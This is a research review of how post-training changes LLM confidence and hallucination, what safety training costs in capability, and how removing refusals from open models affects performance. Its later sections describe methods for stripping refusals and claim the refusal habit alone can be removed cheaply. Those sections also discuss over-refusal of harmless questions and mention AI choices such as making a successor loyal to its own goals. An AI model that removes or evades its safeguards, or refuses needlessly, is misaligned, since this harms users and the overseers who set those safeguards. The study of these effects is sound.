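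A model's confidence can mean at least three things, which may disagree: the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, the confidence it states when asked, and the way it hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction training and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. They also found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

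### The Alignment Paradox

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how post-training changes confidence. The study compared five base models with their developers' released post-trained versions. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions. PopQA supplied 12,509 questions about both famous and obscure entities, and TriviaQA supplied 9,758 trivia questions.

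The researchers measured the model's confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, the words or pieces of words it writes one at a time. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.97, its confidence is the cube root of their product, or just over 0.95. The researchers counted an answer as highly confident if it scored at least 0.95.

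The table gives their main results, with the base model before the arrow and the post-trained model after it. The middle column of percentages is calculated from their counts of right and wrong confident answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
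| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After post-training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, and calibration error grew by a factor of up to 15.5. The first figure is a little misleading because the post-trained models also gave many more confident answers that were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a factor of about 3 to 10, which is still a serious failure. A calibrated model should be wrong no more than 5% of the time when it is at least 95% sure. Every base model met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

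Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be plainly false, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question with some randomness added, the model kept giving the same wrong name for 68% of the confident errors.

These confidence scores come from the model's internal probabilities, which chat users don't see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that post-trained models are sometimes better calibrated when they state their confidence in words. The findings therefore matter most to developers whose software uses those probabilities to decide when to ask a person for help.

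### Where the figures disagree

Some of the results in *The Alignment Paradox* conflict, including those on capability. In the main results, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after post-training, but in a breakdown by test, it rises for every model listed. Mistral-7B, for example, goes from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Weighted by the number of questions, its accuracy rises from about 36% to 48%, whereas in the main results it falls from 52% to 42%.

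The counts of confident errors also differ between analyses. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes 38 in the main results, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in a third analysis. In the main results, post-training multiplies Qwen3-8B's confident errors by 35.4. In the breakdown, the factor is 10.0 for Qwen3-8B and 35.4 for Llama 3 8B.

Differences in prompts or scoring might explain some of this, but the study is not good evidence that post-training makes models either less or more accurate. The finding about calibration is better supported. In the breakdown, too, calibration error increased for every model, and the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from at most 1.3% to between 6% and 15%.

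### Weights or chat format?

A post-trained model normally receives each question inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking, while a base model receives plain text. The template might make the post-trained model overconfident, so Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models without it.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, with chat template | Post-trained, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
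| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base models. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) The changed weights must therefore cause some of the overconfidence.

Huang and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the extra errors to the weights, but their own counts don't support that. Dropping the template removed 766 of the 1,567 extra errors for Mistral-7B, or about half. It removed about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and about 85% for Llama 3 8B. The control is also weaker than they describe. They call the plain prompts identical to those for the base models, but the base models' prompt, as printed, includes two worked examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, while the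 post-trained models got only the question.

Other evidence also makes it plausible that the chat format has an effect of its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which instruction-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. Models learn how to behave inside a chat template during post-training, so both this effect and the one that persists without the template come from post-training. But measuring the change only with the template would overstate how much of the harm persists without it.

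### Confidence stage by stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when the overconfidence appears. One example is the Tülu 3 series, built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They then added reasoning training (reinforcement learning with checkable answers).

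| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Spread of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 38 options |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 17 options |
| Preference training (DPO) | 621 | 12% | 9 options |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 13% | 7 options |

The last column converts the entropy that Huang and colleagues measured, a standard gauge of uncertainty, into the number of equally likely choices that would give the same value. Before post-training, the model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer was equivalent, on average, to a choice among about 38 options. By the end, that number had fallen to 7. Every stage lowered it and made the model's confidence less trustworthy.

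The pattern is less consistent in a second series, built on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The researchers attribute the drop to answer length. The supervised model answered in whole sentences, and ordinary uncertainty about words like "the" and "official" pulled its average confidence below the 0.95 cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The explanation is reasonable, but it shows that the counts depend heavily on the cutoff and the length of the answers.

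Why would preference training inflate confidence? For a single pair of answers, the loss in DPO is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta m)$$

where $m$ measures how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The pressure to widen the gap further is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when $\beta m$ reaches 2 and to 0.02 when it reaches 4, but it never reaches zero. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the preferred answer is true, or on whether the model has any knowledge of the subject. A model that can't learn the missing fact can still lower the loss by becoming more certain.

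Huang and colleagues tested this by capping the gap, with a lower cap where the original model had been less certain. They trained the post-trained Mistral-7B further, both with ordinary DPO and with the cap. After eight passes through the data, the model trained with the cap made 1,559 confident errors, about 35% fewer than the 2,409 made with ordinary DPO, and its accuracy was 47.6% rather than 43.8%. After a single pass, however, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, and with Qwen3-8B it made almost no difference. Pressure to widen the gap without limit can do harm if training goes on long enough, but it probably doesn't explain most of the overconfidence in released models.

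The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict, from Mistral-7B's internal activity, whether a confident answer was right. The classifiers worked about equally well on the base model and on a version trained with ten passes of DPO. Halfway through the network, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time in the base model and 77% after DPO, where chance is 50%. In that experiment, preference training preserved the internal signs of a likely error, but the final layers still produced a near-certain answer.

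### Reasoning training and "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has the same flaw as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The model gets a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this training affects a model's tendency to say that a question has no answer.

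The researchers trained four small open models, two of them already trained to follow instructions, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They also had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems to make them unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers fit. A model with the usual training assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

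Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After the usual training, the four models gave this reply only 0% to 16% of the time on three sets of unanswerable questions. The researchers found that training could cut the rate of abstaining by more than 80%.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for abstaining on those. For the version of Qwen2.5-7B that already followed instructions, the results were:

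| Test | Usual training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, abstained | 8% | 85% |
| Altered competition problems, abstained | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, abstained | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics, correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics, correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023, competition problems, correct | 57% | 50% |

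Guessing therefore depended on what the developers rewarded, and a small change in the training data largely reversed it. On most of the mathematics tests, the change either did not affect scores or lowered them by up to 10 points. It did little for the smallest model, which went from never abstaining on the word problems to abstaining on 4% of them.

The jump on factual questions is impressive because the unanswerable training problems were all mathematical, but it may overstate how well the method works. All five tests of answerable questions were mathematical too, so they can't rule out that the model had started saying "I don't know" to every factual question, including easy ones, which would also have produced a score close to 99%. The data is also somewhat noisy. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable.

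### Which stage each result is about

The results look less contradictory when each is matched with the specific training that varied, rather than with "alignment" as a term for all post-training.

| Result | What varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain invention, OpenAI | Example answers | Fell from 41% to 8% |
| Closed-domain invention, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on human rankings, with a different supervised start | 17%, against 8% for the supervised model |
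| TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on human rankings | Large gain, except in the smallest model |
| Confident errors, Huang and colleagues | All post-training, and each stage of Tülu 3 | Rose in all five pairs and at every stage |
| Abstaining, Shi and colleagues | Reasoning training, with and without unanswerable problems | Collapsed without them, mostly recovered with them |

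None of these comparisons isolated the effect of refusal training. A helpful-only model would still be trained on example answers, preferences and reasoning, so it should keep those stages' effects on faithfulness and truthfulness, along with the overconfidence they cause. A base model's summaries would contain more invented details, but its probabilities would probably be a better guide to whether its factual answers were right.

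Shi and colleagues offer the best support for a link between guardrails and hallucination, because they show that training a model to decline can prevent false answers. However, the model was trained to abstain, and the developers taught it to do so with unsolvable mathematics problems, not harmful requests. Removing a model's refusals would make it invent more if the change also stopped it from admitting ignorance. Only tests on models without refusals can show whether that happens.

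## What safety training costs in ordinary performance

Refusal training often lowers a model's scores, sometimes by a great deal, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the developer does the training. InstructGPT provides no measure of this loss, because OpenAI didn't train it separately to be harmless. Anthropic came closer to measuring it a few months later, and several groups have since tested it more directly.

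### Anthropic's early assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of human comparisons. For helpfulness, people asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful responses, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the worse answer. The researchers then trained models of many sizes on both sets.

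Small models did worse on standard tests after alignment training, a drop that Bai and colleagues called a severe "alignment tax." The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues concluded that the answer to whether alignment training harms capability is "an almost-categorical no" for large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Anthropic study, had also found that modest alignment measures did not compromise large models' performance.

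That answer combines both kinds of training, so a gain from helpfulness could hide a loss from harmlessness. Two other results come closer to separating them. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the reward model, its accuracy at predicting which answer people found more helpful fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Crowdworkers also preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's answers to those of hired writers 56% of the time, and the purely helpful assistant's 51% of the time. The writer comparisons did not fit well with the team's other ratings, so I wouldn't rely much on the five-point difference, but I see no sign in it of a large loss in performance.

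Safety training did make an earlier version of the assistant noticeably worse, as it recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues explain that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness, since a model can score well on hostile prompts just by recognizing them and saying it can't answer. Their data made this worse because the model could learn from it what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

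### The safety tax on reasoning

The most alarming figures since then concern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025, not the team that studied calibration) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. They tried two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has much the same short thought followed by a flat refusal, while those in SafeChain include long reasoning before the answer.

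The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
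| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

With DirectRefusal, the model became very safe but lost 31 points and performed worse than it had before reasoning training. With SafeChain, it lost 7 points but still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

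Their results for two other models make the trade-off look less consistent. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only 1 point on GPQA, though its safety improved only modestly. Huang and colleagues suspected that it lost so little because SafeChain's text originally came from a related DeepSeek model, and so resembled what this model would have written.

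Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model reword the examples in three safety datasets before training it on each one, and averaged its scores on four reasoning tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, own wording |
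|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

When trained on DirectRefusal examples reworded in its own words, the model learned to refuse nearly as well and lost 9 points instead of 39. So most of the damage came from training on text unlike the model's own, not from learning to refuse. Rewording may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's short thoughts, in which case part of the benefit came from letting the model keep thinking at length. The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points were still large.

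The same idea may help explain Anthropic's early results. Bai and colleagues mention that they collected their feedback with models of 52 billion weights, so the data was closest to what their largest models would write, and it was the largest models whose performance didn't drop.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. Ten examples are hardly enough to teach a model what is harmful, so it could probably already recognize harmful requests and learned from the training to refuse them.

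Other kinds of training can lower scores too. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across 14 subjects, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any of this safety training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 57.4%.

### Keeping the cost down

Sun and colleagues treat safety training as a case of continual learning, the problem of teaching a network something new without erasing what it already knows. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most improves safety. Some of that movement may disturb weights that other skills need. The researchers therefore use a small sample of ordinary tasks, typically 100 to 200 examples of each kind, to estimate the directions that matter for general ability, and subtract that part from every safety step:

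$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

$g$ is the original safety step, the $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the directions that matter for general ability, and $\tilde{g}$ is the corrected step applied to the weights. For example, if a model has just two weights, a safety step of (3, 4), and a general ability that depends only on the first weight, then $u = (1, 0)$ and the corrected step is (0, 4), which still improves safety but leaves the first weight unchanged. The important directions change as the weights change, so the method re-estimates them every few steps. It protects only the abilities represented in the sample, and only approximately.

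The researchers trained two chat models on about 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO, with and without this protection.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before / plain / protected | Llama 3.1 8B: before / plain / protected |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (safe handling of harmful requests) | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 |
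| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 / 72.1 / 70.6 | 71.1 / 69.0 / 70.0 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.6 / 66.9 / 72.4 | 46.3 / 34.5 / 43.7 |

Plain safety training barely affected broad knowledge, but it lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 12 points and Llama's by 24. With protection, Qwen handled harmful requests slightly better than the plainly trained version and kept almost all of its instruction following, while Llama recovered about 60% of its loss. The Qwen result shows that a model doesn't have to give up much instruction following in order to refuse. However, Qwen's MMLU score ended up lower with protection than without it.

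In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report better results at much larger scale with a newer method. They train a model on safety and reasoning problems together, and correct a safety step only when it would make reasoning worse. In models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights, they found that this improved safety without compromising general reasoning. This also suggests that the losses in *Safety Tax* are partly due to a crude method, in which the model trains only on safety examples at the end of its training.

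Developers can also start earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with about 1% of the text made up of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that no synthetic documents had been written to match.

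After identical post-training, the average score on seven capability tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the one that had read the synthetic documents throughout, and 47% for models that read them only near the end. Some scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the ordinary model scored 66% and the model that read the documents throughout scored 55%, while instruction following didn't change. The team could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so some of these differences may be chance. The documents also taught the models to avoid behaviors such as deception and power-seeking, which isn't the same as refusing a user's request. Still, the models' behavior changed a lot, with a fairly small drop in average capability scores.

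### Forgetting and gating

A lower score after safety training can mean that the model has forgotten something, or that it still has the ability but declines to use it (gating). Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, then gets 56 right after safety training. If it still answered all 100, it has probably forgotten something. If it answered only 80, it was right 70% of the time, as before, and gating explains the whole drop.

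This check can mislead, because a model might refuse exactly the questions it has become bad at. It also helps to look inside the model, as Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) did in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and measured how close each answer came to the country's average response. For example, if a country's average is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the answer is off by 1.4 out of a possible 3 and scores 1 − 1.4/3, or about 0.53.

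They picked out 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. For OLMo-32B, whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training, the results on these questions were:

| Stage | Questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 18.6% | 0.670 |
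| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled, and the remaining answers got no worse. Zahraei and colleagues inferred how each model would have answered from the probabilities it gave to the survey's options when it refused. Across the models, these suppressed answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. So the models still had the knowledge when they refused, a pattern the researchers call an alignment veto.

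The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and it comes from comparing different questions. When the team widened the set to 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average accuracy disappeared, so I would not conclude that models know most about what they refuse to discuss. The case for gating depends only on the weaker claim that the suppressed answers were about as good as the others, which is well supported.

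Gating doesn't explain every bad answer. The researchers classed 11 of the 29 questions as gated and 9 as handled well. On the other 9, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but were wrong.

### What users lose

A needless refusal leaves the user without an answer, even if the model could have given one. The instruction-trained models in the survey study refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of plainly harmless ones, such as how important family is. High refusal rates aren't inevitable, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive ones.

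Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether safety training reduces helpfulness equally across languages. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, in English and five other languages. For each of four large open models, another language model compared the released version's answers with those of a version with its refusals removed. The researchers define the "safety cost" as how often this judge found the version without refusals more helpful.

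Safety training reduced the performance of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 more in the other languages than in English, even though both developers emphasize multilingual support. The differences between languages were smaller for Llama 3.3. Qwen3 was the exception, losing the most performance in English. Its safety training often failed to take effect in other languages, so it reduced performance only slightly there and provided little protection.

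Refusals accounted for most of the performance loss only on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the released models refused about as rarely as the altered ones, but the judge still often preferred the altered models' answers, usually because they were more informative, with more practical steps and wider coverage. Counting refusals therefore misses some of the loss, because a model can evidently give less informative answers without refusing.

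Yoon and colleagues also ran the cleanest comparison of refusal training among these studies. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B's base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then gave one copy 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English and an average of 41.6% of the time in four other languages. (They left out Korean because the small models wrote it too badly.) The safety-trained copy's disadvantage in English is real but modest, and it includes whatever the other copy gained from its extra ordinary instructions.

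### Agents that use tools

An agent carries out tasks with tools such as email or a database, so safety includes how it handles legitimate requests. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, and scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which earned 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user what the dose should be and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

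Across all of Plaut's training methods, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both goals at once did not improve the tradeoff, since the result fell on the same line.

This is the strongest evidence here for a conflict between safety and usefulness, but there are several reasons to doubt that the conflict always holds. GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested without further training, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, whereas Phi 4, one of the four open models, scored 2.69 and 1.74 before training. So one agent can be much safer than another and almost as helpful. In the recorded task attempts that Plaut used as training data, the two scores were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$). The training for both goals also had far fewer examples. The metformin agent lost a point because the helpfulness score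 rewards finishing the job, not because the agent lost any skill when it learned to ask.

Plaut also measured how much of the safety training survived later training for helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Each $S$ is the safety score after the training named. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.4, safety training alone 2.6, and safety followed by helpfulness 2.4, persistence would be (2.4 − 1.4)/(2.6 − 1.4), or 83%. Measured persistence averaged 84%. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness. Plaut suggests that the cautious behavior may already be close to the best available for helpfulness, so later helpfulness training does little to undo it, but can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.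 The result covers one benchmark, one training method and fairly small models.

### What removing refusals could bring back

If someone removed a model's refusals and changed nothing else, gated abilities should return at once, because the model had them all along. It would answer the survey questions it used to decline and give fuller replies to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Forgotten abilities would not return, so if s1.1-32B really lost skill at mathematics while learning to refuse, it would need more training to regain that skill.

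The model doesn't get worse in either case. It would get worse only if refusal training had created or supported some ability that disappears along with the refusals. The gains in Anthropic's large models are the closest candidate for such an ability, but those models were also trained to be helpful, which more likely caused the gains.

In practice, removing refusals means altering the weights again, and a careless job could do damage of its own.

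## What happens to capability when refusals are removed

Several research groups have removed refusals from finished models and retested them on ordinary tasks. Some of the altered models performed as well as before, and others became much worse. The difference seems to depend mostly on how the researchers changed the weights. The best measurements come from open models, whose weights anyone can download. There is less evidence for the strongest commercial models, and it comes mainly from their developers.

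### Six models and two approaches

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares two ways of removing refusals from six open models with 4 billion to 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models from the same families. One method trained each model further, while the other made a narrower change to its weights. On average, the two methods reduced refusals by about the same amount, though neither removed all of them.

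Halloran ran seven ordinary tests on each model before and after the change. Five are multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. These are ARC's easy and hard sets of school science questions, HellaSwag, PIQA, and WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things an ambiguous sentence refers to. The other two are MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, and IFEval, which tests following exact instructions. Halloran also ran two hallucination tests. One was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the hallucination rate is 100% minus the model's score. The other was TofuEval, in which the model summarizes what a city council meeting covered on a given topic. GPT-4o checked 450 summaries from each model against the transcripts.

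In the table, the performance loss is a percentage of the original score, averaged over the seven tests. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 58.1 under the harsher approach, a drop of 10.2 points, or about 15%.

| Model | Performance lost: harsher / gentler | TruthfulQA hallucination: before / harsher / gentler | Unfaithful summaries: before / harsher / gentler |
|---|---|---|---|
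| Qwen3-4B | 11.8% / 0.6% | 47.2% / 60.4% / 48.1% | 34.0% / 67.3% / 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% / 0.0% | 53.8% / 64.0% / 56.6% | 54.7% / 96.7% / 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.4% / 0.3% | 50.6% / 59.8% / 54.1% | 30.7% / 78.0% / 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 2.8% / 5.4% | 51.8% / 59.6% / 54.6% | 38.7% / 69.3% / 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 14.3% / 1.1% | 58.7% / 65.6% / 64.9% | 25.3% / 91.3% / 22.7% |
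| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 14.9% / 5.5% | 54.7% / 61.0% / 60.1% | 22.7% / 50.7% / 26.7% |

The harsher approach reduced the models' ordinary performance by 13.4% on average, and the gentler one reduced it by 2.2%. Nearly half of the harsher approach's loss came from IFEval, a test of instruction following, where scores fell by about 42% on average, compared with just under 9% on the other six tests. Following instructions is much of what post-training adds to a base model, so the harsher approach may have undone some of the helpfulness training along with the refusals. Under the gentler approach, IFEval scores rose slightly in four of the six models and never fell by more than a point.

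### The reasoning models

The gentler approach barely affected the three chat models, but two of the three reasoning models lost about 5%. Most of that loss was on science questions. Both models dropped about 9 points on the easy ARC set, but they got better at following instructions. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model lost more under the gentler approach (5.4%) than under the harsher one (2.8%), the reverse of the usual order.

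These two models could be evidence that guardrails support ability, because reasoning might depend on safety training in a way that ordinary chat doesn't. But the 4-billion-weight model is a poor example, because the gentler change damaged it more than the harsher one did, even though it still refused most harmful requests afterwards. The harsher change removed more of its refusals, so it should have done more damage if missing refusals were the cause.

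More likely, the gentler approach, which researchers first developed on ordinary chat models, is less precise on reasoning models and disturbs something besides refusals. The tests may also have suited these models badly. Halloran ran the science, common-sense and knowledge tests without the chat format because the format lowered every model's scores. Without it, the reasoning models may not have worked through the questions as they normally would. The 4-billion-weight reasoning model scored 38% on IFEval before anyone altered it, compared with 87% for the chat model of the same size.

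### Invented facts

The summarizing test is the closest match to the InstructGPT finding that people cite, since it also measures whether a model sticks to a text it has been given. Before any change, about 34% of the six models' summaries contained something the transcript didn't support. The harsher approach raised that share by 41.2 points, to about 76%, while the gentler approach lowered it by 1.7 points. That small improvement is weak evidence of a real gain, because it comes almost entirely from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. But a model can evidently lose many of its refusals and remain as faithful to its sources as before.

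The TruthfulQA results give the guardrails argument more support. The hallucination rate rose in all six models under both approaches, by an average of 8.9 points under the harsher one and 3.6 under the gentler one. In the two larger reasoning models, the gentler approach did nearly as much harm as the harsher one (6.2 points against 6.9, and 5.4 against 6.3). Since the two approaches are quite different but both remove refusals, the loss of refusals is a plausible cause. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a habit of caution might help a model avoid the false answer. This explanation is a guess, and the effect is modest, but it is the clearest sign in these results that refusals might help a model perform well.

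Neither test was designed to measure whether a model still admits that it doesn't know something. Shi and colleagues' work on unanswerable questions suggests that the most plausible way removing guardrails could increase hallucination is by making the model less likely to admit this. Halloran's figures don't settle whether that happens.

### Why the gap between the approaches matters

If the models had lost performance because they no longer refused, both approaches should have produced a similar loss. The reasoning is easier to check with symbols. Let $R$ be the average loss that comes from having fewer refusals, and let $E$ be the loss from an approach's side effects. Since the two approaches reduced refusals by about the same amount, $R$ should be roughly the same for both:

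$$R + E_{\text{harsher}} = 13.4 \qquad\qquad R + E_{\text{gentler}} = 2.2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the harsher approach's side effects lowered scores by 11.2 percentage points more than the gentler approach's did, whatever the value of $R$. Unless the gentler approach's side effects improved the scores, $R$ can't be more than 2.2, so missing refusals would explain at most about a sixth of the harsher approach's loss, and possibly none of it.

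This calculation is rough. It assumes that the two kinds of loss add up, and it uses averages over models that kept some of their refusals, so a model with none left might lose more. A defender of the guardrails argument could also object that the gentler approach removes only the outward habit of refusing, while the harsher one removes a deeper layer of safety training on which ability depends. That defender may be right, but someone who wants a model without refusals could then remove only the habit, with little loss of ability.

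### The missing control

The harsher approach both removed refusals and trained the model on new text. Halloran's comparison shows that the training, or something that came with it, probably caused most of the capability loss. It doesn't show what would have happened if the models had gone through the same amount of training and kept their refusals.

To test whether retraining alone caused the loss, someone would need to train a second copy of each model for just as long on the same amount of harmless text, make sure it still refused harmful requests, and run the same tests. If this copy also lost about 13%, retraining alone would account for the loss. If it lost only 2%, the more likely cause would be the content of the new text, or some interaction between retraining and the loss of refusals. Keeping the refusals in place is hard, because even harmless training can weaken them by accident.

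In one of Halloran's later experiments, the models that had been through the gentler approach received further training on 243,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. This brought back many of their refusals, while their ordinary performance and hallucination rates changed little. Further training therefore doesn't have to be destructive, and refusals can return without much effect on a model's other abilities. This is only a partial hint and can't replace the control, because the training differed from the harsher approach in both content and intensity.

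The style of the training text can also reduce capability. When Xie and colleagues trained a reasoning model to refuse, most of the damage came from examples written in a style unlike the model's own. The same could easily happen when a model is trained to stop refusing.

### From 1 billion to 405 billion weights

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 study from the research organization FAR.AI, comes closer to providing the missing control and covers a much wider range of model sizes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues altered five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They retrained some copies to remove refusals and others on entirely harmless material. They also tried the gentler approach on all but the largest model.

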